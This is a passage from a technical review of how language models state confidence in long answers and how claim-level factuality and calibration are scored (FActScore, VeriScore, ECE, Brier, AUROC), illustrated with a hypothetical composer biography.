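| Errors expected among the four claims checked | 0.2 | 1.64 | 0.2 |
| Errors expected among the other 36 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Chance that the corrected biography has no errors, if errors are independent | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Checks needed to find 1.64 errors on average | 33 | 4 | 33 |

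It makes no difference which four claims the reader checks in the even biography, but in the uneven one, a reader who knows which claims are weak finds about eight times as many errors as one who picks at random. Weak claims may take longer to check, since they are often weak because good sources are scarce. But each is 41 times as likely to be false as an ordinary claim, so checking the weak claims first finds more errors in the same time unless they take more than 41 times as long to check.

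A reader who sees only the notice under the uneven biography, and sensibly gives every claim a credence of 0.95, will be perfectly calibrated, since 38 of the 40 claims are true on average. But this reader will trust the four weak claims as much as the other 36, and may well put one of them in a concert programme, because the disclaimer, though coherent, doesn't identify which claims are weak.

### Judging an answer by what readers predict from it

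Paterson's requirement concerns where the doubt lies. Readers also need to know how strong it is, and they can't tell a credence of 0.59 from one of 0.9 if both are written as "probably". Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, proposed a way to measure the location and strength of doubt together, by looking at what readers do with the text.

In their set-up, a model writes a long text in response to an open request. A reader later gets a question on the same subject and uses the text to assign a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. This definition avoids having to decide what confidence a paragraph as a whole expresses. It also makes calibration depend on the reader, because two readers may draw different forecasts from the same hedge.

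Band and colleagues train a model by rewarding it with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. This is a proper scoring rule, so the average reward is highest when the reader's forecast matches the true probabilities. Suppose a tester picks claims at random from the uneven biography and asks readers how likely each one is to be true. If readers take the flat text to be 99.9 per cent reliable, the average reward is −0.35. If a disclaimer lowers their confidence to 95 per cent for every claim, it is −0.20. If marks in the text lead them to 99 per cent for the strong claims and 59 per cent for the weak ones, it is −0.12. So the blanket disclaimer helps readers who would otherwise be too trusting, and marks help them further. In the even biography, marks can't improve on −0.20.

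In the first stage of training, Band and colleagues had Llama 2 7B, a small model Meta released in 2023, write many paragraphs in response to the same request. A larger model then merged these into one paragraph, with statements of confidence that reflected how often each claim had appeared. If 90 per cent of the drafts named one band and 5 per cent named another, the merged paragraph would include how likely each was. Training on such paragraphs taught the small model to express confidence. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote new paragraphs and received the reward described above. Human readers would have been too slow, so two other models took their place. One extracted the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability.

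Band and colleagues compared the new model with the same small model trained only to be correct, without statements of confidence. On held-out trivia questions, both people and simulated readers made much better calibrated and at least equally accurate forecasts when they used the new model's paragraphs. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions. It also carried over to biographies of 500 people, a task the model had not trained on, where the researchers scored confidence claim by claim. GPT-4 was far more accurate than any version of the small model but not noticeably better calibrated.

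They also checked that the stated confidences covered a wide range. This matters because a model that stated its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim would have no calibration error, but its confidences would not help anyone tell good claims from bad. The reader who gives 0.95 to every claim in the uneven biography has the same problem.

Individual biographies are less impressive than the averages suggest. In a sample paragraph about Rory Byrne, who designed Formula One cars, the model was 75 per cent confident that he had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren and was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. It was right to hedge his birthplace, but both countries were wrong, since Byrne is South African. Band and colleagues also suspect that some of the gain in accuracy on biographies came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. And since many of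 the hedges were percentages, the experiments don't establish how well people would have understood hedges in ordinary words.

Later methods, such as *LoVeC*, also train models to state confidence within long answers. Other work has returned to expressing confidence in words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) presents a large set of hedging expressions with human judgements of how much confidence they convey, and a small program that converts hedges into scores and needs little computing power. A tester can use such a program to compare how much confidence "she may have studied in Paris" conveys to people with how often claims hedged that way are true.

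### What readers do with notices and hedges

The warnings in current products are less specific than the notice under the biography. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) gives "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as ChatGPT's standard warning. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) say that warnings that models make mistakes and need double-checking are ubiquitous on the major platforms. Such warnings are about the system and would be just as true under a flawless answer, so a reader learns nothing from them about the answer at hand.

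There is little good evidence on what such warnings do. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. On a five-point scale, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and placement made no significant difference. They also rated its influence at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, which casts doubt on the measure. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so more trustworthy, but the study is too small to tell whether this reaction is common.

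The evidence on confidence labels is better. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one right or wrong chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Most people also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, which was a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85 or 30), or a phrase alongside source icons, such as "plant experts agree". People rated answers shown with high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those shown with low confidence 3.62. Their ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence indicator and the answer's correctness therefore had similarly small effects on people's ratings.

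Warren and colleagues then told people whether the answer was correct. Trust fell by 1.42 points on average if it was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right, and the kind of indicator people had seen no longer made a significant difference. High confidence on a wrong answer lowered trust more than low confidence on a right one, so the researchers suggest that developers lean towards caution. This seems right up to a point, but labelling nearly everything "low confidence" amounts to a blanket disclaimer. The experiment also paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers by design, so the indicators contained no information about correctness. It therefore measures how far people follow a label, but not how much they would gain from an informative one.

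Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues asked eight users in interviews what "confidence" meant to them. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. Several switched between meanings during the interview. For the even biography, these two numbers are 13 and 95 per cent, so a single figure under a long answer could badly mislead either group. One of the eight, a 17-year-old, suggested that the chatbot highlight or bold the less certain parts and ask users to fact-check them, which is roughly what Paterson requires of authors.

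Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show doubt in more detail. Each of their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of the participants saw no indication of doubt. The rest saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability.

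| Doubt shown for | Agreed with the model | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (of 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 34% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | no significant change | 4.09 | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 25% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | no significant change | 4.16 | 65% |

Highlighting words made people agree with the model more, even though the highlights were meant as a warning. Scores for each step made them less confident in their own answers and less inclined to check. None of the displays significantly changed how often people were right.

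Villavicencio and colleagues see the drop in checking as a move towards relying on the model and its doubt scores. But people who saw a score for each step searched the web for 34 per cent of the wrong answers and only 16 per cent of the right ones, while people who saw no display of doubt showed no significant difference of this kind. The step scores may therefore have helped people search where it was most useful, as marks do in the uneven biography. These people were right about as often as the others, with less searching. The experiment can't settle this, because the three displays differed not only in detail but also in how the researchers obtained and drew the scores, and the model's scores were often overconfident.

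Small changes in wording matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but", while an impersonal mention of uncertainty had less effect. Warren and colleagues mention a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more right ones. Marking a true claim may therefore lead readers to reject it, and on average more than half of the four weak claims in the uneven biography are true.

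Readers aren't very good at finding doubtful claims for themselves. In the study by Mei and colleagues, readers became suspicious of both highly specific details and vague passages. When they knew little about a subject, they often felt unsure about the whole text and couldn't say which part worried them. A blanket disclaimer leaves readers in the same state, and people who ask a model about an obscure composer are likely to be in it already.

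Most users check chatbot answers sometimes, but not always. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 39 said they never verified what a chatbot told them and 14 said they always did. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) likewise concludes that people often rely on models and rarely check them systematically. Since most readers will check only a few claims, the realistic comparison is between choosing those claims well and choosing them at random.

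### The case against marking everything

When every claim deserves the same doubt, as in the even biography, writing "probably" 40 times adds nothing to the sentence "I am about 95 per cent sure of each of these claims" and makes the text tiresome to read. In the uneven biography, marking all 40 claims would do harm, because readers couldn't tell the four hedges that matter from the other 36. Even a claim at 0.99 is open to some doubt, so a writer who took the duty to mark doubts literally would hedge nearly everything.

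A better rule is to mark a claim when the doubt would change what the reader does with it. For a reader who relies on any claim with a probability above 0.9, four claims in the uneven biography need marks. An encyclopedia editor who requires a probability of 0.995 should check every claim, and the writer can say so in one sentence. A model often doesn't know which kind of reader it is writing for, which is one reason to let readers choose how much doubt they see. The display that highlighted individual words let users set the threshold.

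People may also stop noticing hedges, as they are said to do with warning notices. Todkar suggests this explains why a banner at the top of the AI texts had so little influence, but the ratings were 3.11 with the banner and 3.12 without any disclaimer, so there is hardly a result to explain. The worry is still reasonable, because readers who check a dozen hedged claims and find them all true will probably not check the next one.

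Mei and colleagues argue that showing doubt is only the first step, since a long answer may contain more doubtful passages than readers have time to check. Their system, U-Lens, groups the doubtful material into items to inspect, ranks them by priority and suggests what to do about each. They allowed 18 people a limited amount of checking before handing an answer on, and compared U-Lens with a display that showed only confidence. With U-Lens, people checked more efficiently, spread their effort better and found the task less demanding. This resembles the situation in the two-biography comparison, although both displays marked doubts where they occurred instead of relying on a notice alone.

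The most serious objection is that a model's hedges may not match its real chances of being right. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) tested this on short answers by measuring how often a model was right when it used each hedging phrase. The results changed considerably with the kind of question, following the model's general accuracy on the new questions. A reader who had learned what "fairly certain" meant from a model's answers about sport might then misread the phrase in its answers about music. The researchers note that hedging in long texts is more complicated still.

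Marking the wrong claims can be worse than marking none. Suppose the writer of the uneven biography marks four claims, but only two of them are weak. A reader who checks the marked claims will find 0.84 errors on average, about half of what they would have found with accurate marks. The unmarked claims are a larger problem, because a reader who thinks each is 99 per cent certain will expect 0.36 errors among them, when the average is 1.16. If the writer had marked four claims at random, that average would be 1.8. With only a blanket disclaimer, readers would at least have had some doubt about every claim.

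Citations also mark individual claims, though they signal confidence instead of doubt, and they can fail in the same way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust although they only weakly supported the answer. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed a chatbot's links to websites that didn't exist.

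A company should therefore test its marks before relying on them, and keep a notice about the whole answer for errors that marks on single claims can't cover, such as writing about the wrong composer. But the notice must be consistent with the marks. Once the four weak claims in the uneven biography are marked "probably", the other 36 have only 0.36 expected errors in total, so the chance that at least one of them is false is at most 0.36. A notice that the unhedged claims probably include an error would contradict the writer's own credences. "This answer probably contains an error" is still coherent if a false hedged claim counts as an error, though a biographer who wrote "she probably studied in Paris" might fairly object to counting it as one.

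## How is the truth of each claim, and the confidence in it, scored?

Judging whether a writer has hedged the right claims requires checking which claims are true. People who test language models now usually use other models to do this. A program splits an answer into claims, looks for evidence about each one and decides whether the evidence supports it. If the claims come with confidences, the tester can then compare those with the verdicts.

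### Split, search, verify

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for scoring answers claim by claim in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split the biographies into atomic facts, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. An answer's FActScore is its factual precision, the share of its facts that the source supports. A system's FActScore is the average over the requests it doesn't decline. ChatGPT scored 58.3 per cent, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5 per cent.

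Min and colleagues split sentences because one often mixes truth and error. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 per cent of them combined supported and unsupported facts. The score rests on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly meet the first two. The third is harder to accept, because naming the wrong teacher lowers the score of the composer's biography as much as giving the wrong day for a premiere.

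Checking by hand cost four dollars a biography, so later work focused on automatic checkers. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, and SAFE, a checker that searches Google instead of Wikipedia. SAFE extracts the claims, rewrites vague references such as "his film", and discards claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both methods try to verify everything. SAFE's method extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" from a sample of texts that included model answers, web pages and Reddit anecdotes. It also turned one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with any details of time or place needed to identify it. It processes each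 sentence with its neighbours, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step. It then uses each claim as a Google query, and a model judges the claim against up to ten results.

Annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. The test was a little unfair because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. They also objected that the check removed claims worth verifying.

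Several recent benchmarks keep this pipeline but change the questions. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore on five of them. Before any special training, Qwen3-14B scored 43 on biographies and 78 on FactBench, so a factuality score means little unless the reader knows the questions.

### Counting what is missing

Precision alone rewards saying very little. A biography consisting of the sentence "She was a composer" would score 100 per cent. SAFE therefore added a measure of recall, based on the number of claims K that a good answer should contain. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

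precision P = S/T, recall R = min(1, S/K), and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The table compares the composer's biography, in which 38 of 40 claims are supported, with a shorter and a longer version.

| Answer | Precision | F1 if K = 10 | F1 if K = 40 | F1 if K = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
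| 40 claims, 38 supported | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 60 claims, 48 supported | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Each version scores higher at one value of K. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared, so a model's score depends partly on how many claims the other models' answers contain. They concede that F1@K favours long answers, and that it is debatable whether longer answers are better.

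The formula also sets a low bar for including a claim. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, its F1 simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported raises the expected score whenever p is greater than S/(T + K), which is half the current score. Suppose K is 40 and a biography has 28 supported claims out of 30. Its score is 0.80, so adding any claim with a probability above 0.40 raises its expected score. That is lower than any Lockean threshold for belief, since those all lie above one half.

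K also doesn't determine which claims an answer should contain. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that explains how she was excluded from the succession but omits how she returned to it. Every statement in it is supported, but an important fact is missing. VeriFact and its benchmark, FactRBench, use a newer approach that measures recall against a list of reference facts. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua* that someone has to choose those facts, just as someone has to choose K. They report only precision.

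### The count depends on the splitting

Suppose an answer about another composer includes the claim that she was "born in Lyon in 1921". Counted as one claim, this has a 0.80 probability of being true. If a splitter separates the place from the year, the place has a probability of 0.90 and the year 0.85. Expected precision is the average of the claims' probabilities, so splitting raises it from 0.80 to 0.875, although the answer is the same and the chance that both parts are right is still 0.80.

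Splitting also raises the expected number of errors from 0.20 to 0.25, because there is a 0.05 chance that both details are wrong, which now counts as two errors instead of one. A splitter that listed "she was born" as a third claim would raise the average to 0.92.

The effect can be large. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, graded the same biographies by claim and by sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72 per cent of the claims were correct but only 46 per cent of the sentences. Part of the gap arose because the researchers dropped subjective claims but kept every sentence.

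VeriScore would treat "born in Lyon in 1921" as one claim, so an answer with the wrong year would get no credit for it. Liu and colleagues think this is too harsh. Their system records a core statement, here that she was born in Lyon, and attaches the year as a qualifier. It scores the core and each qualifier separately, so an answer with the right city and the wrong year gets half the credit. When the system searches for evidence, it still keeps the year attached to the birth, which a list of separate fragments would not ensure.

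On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, and VeriScore's by 9.0. The paper's main model did the splitting and checking for both. The gap between the two methods is small, and the human score was itself a share of atomic facts, which favours methods that split finely. A reader who needs the city and the year to be right together might reasonably prefer VeriScore's stricter count.

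Splitters also don't always identify the same claims as people do. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compares model-made lists of claims with human-written ones for 635 sentences. The best set-up, using Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 of 81.8 out of 100. This score measures overlap in wording, so some of the shortfall may be harmless paraphrase.

### When the checker is wrong

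Min and colleagues report that their automatic checker has an error rate below 2 per cent. This rate is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. When ChatGPT did the checking with the help of retrieved passages, it gave its own biographies a score of 65.1 per cent, against a human score of 58.3, mostly because it accepted unsupported facts. A method built on a small Llama model gave them 58.7, although it was worse at judging individual facts. Both methods ranked the three systems correctly. But scoring confidence requires accurate verdicts on individual facts, which an accurate average does not guarantee.

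Individual verdicts are less reliable. Song and colleagues' trained verifier reached an F1 of 0.84 against human judgements. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports a combined rate of 6.4 per cent for splitting and labelling errors in a hand check of 30 samples.

An error rate of this size matters a great deal for the composer's biography, where only two of the 40 claims are false, though it mattered little when ChatGPT got two facts in five wrong. If a checker misjudges 6 per cent of both true and false claims, it will wrongly reject about 2.3 of the 38 true claims and correctly reject about 1.9 of the two false ones. The measured precision is then 0.90 instead of 0.95, and more than half of the claims it rejects are true.

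VeriScore also counts a claim as unsupported whether search results contradict it or are inconclusive, so an unsupported claim may be true. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55 per cent, contradicted 3 per cent and were inconclusive for 42 per cent. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which no search result confirmed or contradicted. This is a serious problem when scoring a biography of a minor composer, because the web may have very little about her. If a search finds nothing about her teacher, the biography's score falls as much as if it had named the wrong one.

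Crediting irrelevant claims inflates the score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that the usual metrics give credit for any supported claim, even one that has nothing to do with the question. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, the precision of models that answered at length fell by 4 to 15 percentage points. So the relevance check that VeriScore dropped had some use, even if it also deleted good claims. The score also depends on whether irrelevant claims are counted as failures or left out of the total. Min and colleagues' annotators counted them as failures, and leaving them out would have raised ChatGPT's score from 58 to 65 per cent.

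Amatya and colleagues also varied the source of evidence, the value of K and the model that acted as judge. Each change moved the scores more than any of the five training methods they compared. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore be due entirely to differences in measurement.

### Where the confidence comes from

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares several ways of estimating a model's confidence in each claim. In one, the model answers the same question again, 20 times in this study, and the confidence is the share of new answers that support the claim.

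Suppose that of 20 new answers, nine give the composer's birthplace as Lyon, one gives Nantes and ten don't mention it. Counting all 20 gives a confidence of 0.45 in Lyon, and counting only the ten that mention a birthplace gives 0.90. The first method did far better in the experiments, apparently because when a model doesn't repeat a detail, that is a sign the detail is doubtful. Neither method can detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

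Asking the model directly takes less work. The tester can show it a claim, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability the model assigns to the word "True". This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide. The tester can instead ask the model to rate the claim from 0 to 10, which works with any chatbot.

### Three scores for confidence

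Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The tester sorts the claims into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of claims that are true, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more claims. Suppose one bin has 100 claims with an average confidence of 0.95, and 80 are true, while another has 100 claims with an average confidence of 0.55, and 50 are true. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.10.

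The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A claim given a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, and lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, like the logarithmic reward that Band and colleagues used.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks true claims above false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

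The uneven biography, with 36 claims at 0.99 and four at 0.59, shows how the scores differ. The table gives the scores that four ways of stating confidence would receive across many such biographies.

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every claim | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for every claim | 0 | 0.048 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for strong claims, 0.59 for weak ones | 0 | 0.033 | 0.88 |
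| 0.79 for strong claims, 0.39 for weak ones | 0.20 | 0.073 | 0.88 |

If 95% of claims are true and a model gives every claim a confidence of 0.95, it has a perfect ECE but an AUROC no better than guessing. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score because of cases like this. *Think Through Uncertainty* gives AUROC the most weight because the other two scores can both reward a model for predicting the average.

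That is right about ECE but only partly right about the Brier score, which is lower, and so better, for the informative confidences (0.033 against 0.048). But 0.048 already looks excellent. Most of a Brier score reflects how accurate the claims are, regardless of how informative the confidences are. A model that is right half the time and always states 0.5 scores 0.25, about five times the score of the equally uninformative model in the table. Brier scores are therefore best compared on the same set of claims.

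AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Lowering all of them by 0.2 leaves it at 0.88. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about a model that inflates all its confidences equally. Such a shift matters to a reader who checks every claim below 0.9. With the confidences in the last row, that reader would check all 40, when only four need it.

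A model can also have a high AUROC without helping a reader tell which claims in a single answer are true. Suppose a model writes equally long biographies of famous and obscure composers. Its claims are 99 per cent accurate for the famous composers and 59 per cent accurate for the obscure ones, and it gives those percentages as its confidence in each claim. If a tester pools all the claims, the AUROC is 0.80. Within any one biography, every claim has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

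Mistakes by the checker also lower measured AUROC. If a model gives full confidence to its true claims and none to its false ones, its AUROC should be 1. But if the checker gets 6 per cent of verdicts wrong, the measured AUROC is 0.92 when 72 per cent of the claims are true. When 95 per cent are true, it is only 0.72, because most of the claims the checker calls false are true ones that the model correctly gave full confidence. As models become more accurate, checkers have to improve too, or the tests will underrate good confidence scores.

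### How well models do

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested seven models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, all of them now old. They answered questions from three sets: biographies, LongFact and WildHallu, which asks about things that real users had brought up with chatbots. Repeated sampling was the most robust method, with an ECE between 0.06 and 0.14 depending on the model and the questions, and often close to 0.10. Its AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.84. (The study also scores confidence in whole answers, where the errors were generally smaller.)

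Larger models did no better than smaller ones when the confidence came from sampling, but they were much better at rating their own claims. On biographies, the ECE of the ratings was 0.42 for the smallest Qwen2 model and 0.11 for the largest. Combining ratings with sampling worked better than either alone, and lowered the ECE on biographies to 0.04 for the smaller Llama model.

The choice of score can change which method looks best. For the smaller Llama model on LongFact, ratings had the better ECE (0.035, against 0.085 for sampling), but sampling had the better AUROC (0.77, against 0.67 for ratings). A company that chose ratings for their lower ECE would give its readers less help in finding the errors.

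The study divided each answer's claims, in order, into five equal parts and found that confidence also varied with position. When the models judged their own claims, confidence fell from beginning to end. When confidence was measured by sampling, it was lowest in the middle, probably because biographies open and close with general remarks, such as "made a significant impact in their field", that appear in nearly every draft. Min and colleagues had found that facts near the end of an answer were less accurate than earlier ones. If that also held for these models, there would be some reason to doubt a confident closing paragraph.

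Results from 2026 on newer models are not much better. Bouchard and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4, without search, on biographies and on questions about science and geography. They compared each answer with ten further drafts. The best method for each model and set of questions had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, and few methods had an ECE below 0.1. The models' stated confidence did worse than comparison with the drafts.

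Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoided the unreliable checker by giving more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, long tasks with exactly one right answer, such as multiplying matrices or writing out the complement of a strand of DNA. A program could then mark every number or letter with certainty. When Amit and colleagues compared each number or letter only with others in the same answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, which is little better than guessing, and checker errors can't explain this. Models may, however, be better at telling which dates in a biography they are unsure of.

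They also compared models trained to reason before answering with otherwise identical models that were not. Reasoning made the answers more accurate and lowered the ECE, but it reduced AUROC by 23 per cent on average. The improvement in accuracy statistically explained the improvement in ECE. A model that is highly confident about everything becomes better calibrated when it is right more often, even if it gets worse at identifying its own mistakes.

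Adjusting the numbers afterwards doesn't solve this. A tester can replace each confidence with the measured accuracy of its bin. Of the adjustments Amit and colleagues tried, this gave the lowest ECE, but it also made the ranking worse, presumably because every claim in a bin gets the same number.

The experiment also showed that errors cluster. Answers that began without mistakes usually stayed correct, but once 15 per cent of the earlier units were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. To test whether the early mistakes caused the later ones, Amit and colleagues inserted errors into the DNA answers and had the models continue from there, and accuracy fell. None of factual precision, ECE, the Brier score and pooled AUROC measures this clustering.

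## How should the answer as a whole be scored?

The clustering of errors doesn't affect the share of claims that are true, but it changes how many answers are free of error. Anyone who wants one score for a whole answer therefore has to decide what it should measure. Papers and system cards use "response-level" for three quantities: the share of an answer's claims that are true, the number that are false, and whether any claim is false.

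### Share, number, or any error at all

Suppose a model issues a forecast about each answer before anyone checks it. Calibration then means something different for each quantity.

| Target | Forecast for the composer's biography | The forecasts are calibrated if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true claims | 0.95 | answers with this forecast have 95 per cent of their claims true on average |
| Number of errors | 2 | answers with this forecast contain two errors on average |
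| Any error | 0.87, if errors are independent | 87 per cent of answers with this forecast contain at least one error |

For a single answer of known length, the share of true claims and the number of true claims carry the same information. But when a tester combines answers of different lengths, the average of their shares can differ from the share of all claims that are true. Suppose one answer makes two claims and another makes 38, and each contains one error. The average of the two shares is 74 per cent, but 95 per cent of the 40 claims are true. FActScore averages over answers, while OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts claims across all responses, so the two methods could score the same answers quite differently.

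A single confidence score for a long answer is ambiguous. Huang, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) that a confidence of 80 per cent can mean an 80 per cent chance that the whole answer is right, or certainty that 80 per cent of it is. Warren and colleagues found both interpretations among the chatbot users they interviewed.

Huang and colleagues replace the single number with a distribution that assigns a probability to each level of correctness. If errors in the composer's biography are independent, the probabilities are about 0.13 for no errors, 0.27 for one, 0.28 for two, 0.19 for three and 0.14 for more. All the forecasts in the table can be calculated from this distribution, as can others, such as a 0.68 chance of at most two errors.

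Huang and colleagues also treat correctness as a distribution, because people who grade long answers disagree. GPT-4 did the grading for most of the tasks. Grades typically ran from 0 to 5 and could reflect coherence and helpfulness as well as truth. Huang and colleagues estimated a model's confidence either by having it grade its own answer repeatedly or by measuring how similar the answer was to others it had written to the same question. They adapt calibration error by computing it separately for each grade. Of the answers that a model gives a 30 per cent chance of deserving a 4, 30 per cent should get a 4. The final score averages these errors, with more weight on common grades.

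The better way of measuring confidence depended on the task. Averaged over five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, comparison with other answers had an error of 0.18 on a set of factual questions, while self-grading had an error of 0.29. On news summaries, self-grading had an error of 0.15 and comparison 0.65.

The method is better suited to measuring graded quality than to measuring whether an answer contains any error. On a six-point scale, a biography with one wrong date may well get the same grade as a flawless one. If only one answer in eight is perfect, the error in a model's forecasts of perfection makes up only an eighth of the score.

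### Why answers can look better calibrated than their claims

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, ten with a confidence of 1.0 and ten with 0.6, and eight claims in each group are true. The average confidence is 0.8, and so is the share of true claims, so the forecast for the whole answer is right. Yet the model is overconfident by 0.2 in the first group and underconfident by 0.2 in the second. A reader who trusted the claims stated with certainty would accept two of the four false ones.

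*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* measured calibration for both individual claims and whole answers. For whole answers, it compared the average confidence in an answer's claims with the share of those claims that were true. Calibration nearly always looked better for answers than for claims. With confidence from repeated sampling, the smaller Llama model's expected calibration error (ECE) on biographies was 0.10 by claim and 0.06 by answer. On LongFact it was 0.09 and 0.03. The difference was larger when a small Mistral model judged its own claims with the context in view. Its ECE on biographies was 0.25 by claim and 0.08 by answer.

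The Brier scores differ even more, but much of that difference comes from how they are calculated. For the same Llama model and biographies, the score was 0.178 by claim and 0.033 by answer. A claim is either true or false, so a confidence of 0.95 is always off by at least 0.05, whereas the share of true claims in a long answer can come very close to 0.95. If the 40 claims of the composer's biography are independent and calibrated, the expected Brier score is 0.048 by claim and 0.0012 by answer. The score by answer is 40 times lower even though the claims and confidences are the same.

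There were a few exceptions. For example, when a small Qwen2 model rated its own claims on LongFact, its ECE was lower by claim (0.035) than by answer (0.044). This can happen because claim-level calibration pools claims from many answers, so calibration errors in one answer can cancel those in another.

Good calibration for claims doesn't guarantee good calibration for answers either. Suppose half of a model's answers are about famous composers, each with ten claims at 0.9 confidence and ten at 0.8. The other half are about obscure composers, each with ten claims at 0.9 and ten at 0.6. The claims at 0.8 and 0.6 are true as often as stated. The claims at 0.9 are always true for the famous composers but true only 80 per cent of the time for the obscure ones. Pooled, the claims are perfectly calibrated at every level of confidence. But the answers about famous composers are 90 per cent true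 against a forecast of 85, and those about obscure composers are 70 per cent true against a forecast of 75.

The study also asked models about the whole answer at once. The Llama model's probability that its biography was true had an ECE of 0.45, far worse than the ECE from averaging its confidences in the individual claims. Part of the error may arise because the model interprets "Is this biography true?" as "Is all of it true?" Its probability should then often be low, which worsens its score because many of the claims were true.

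### Errors that come together

Calibrated claims put limits on the chance of a flawless answer, but they don't determine it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 biographies of 40 claims each and gives every claim a confidence of 0.95. In 800 of the biographies, each claim has a 0.99 chance of being true. In the other 200, where the sources are poor, the chance is 0.79. Overall, 95 per cent of the claims are true, so they are calibrated. If the errors within each biography are independent, about 46 per cent of the biographies contain an error, whereas multiplying the stated confidences would put the figure at 87 per cent.

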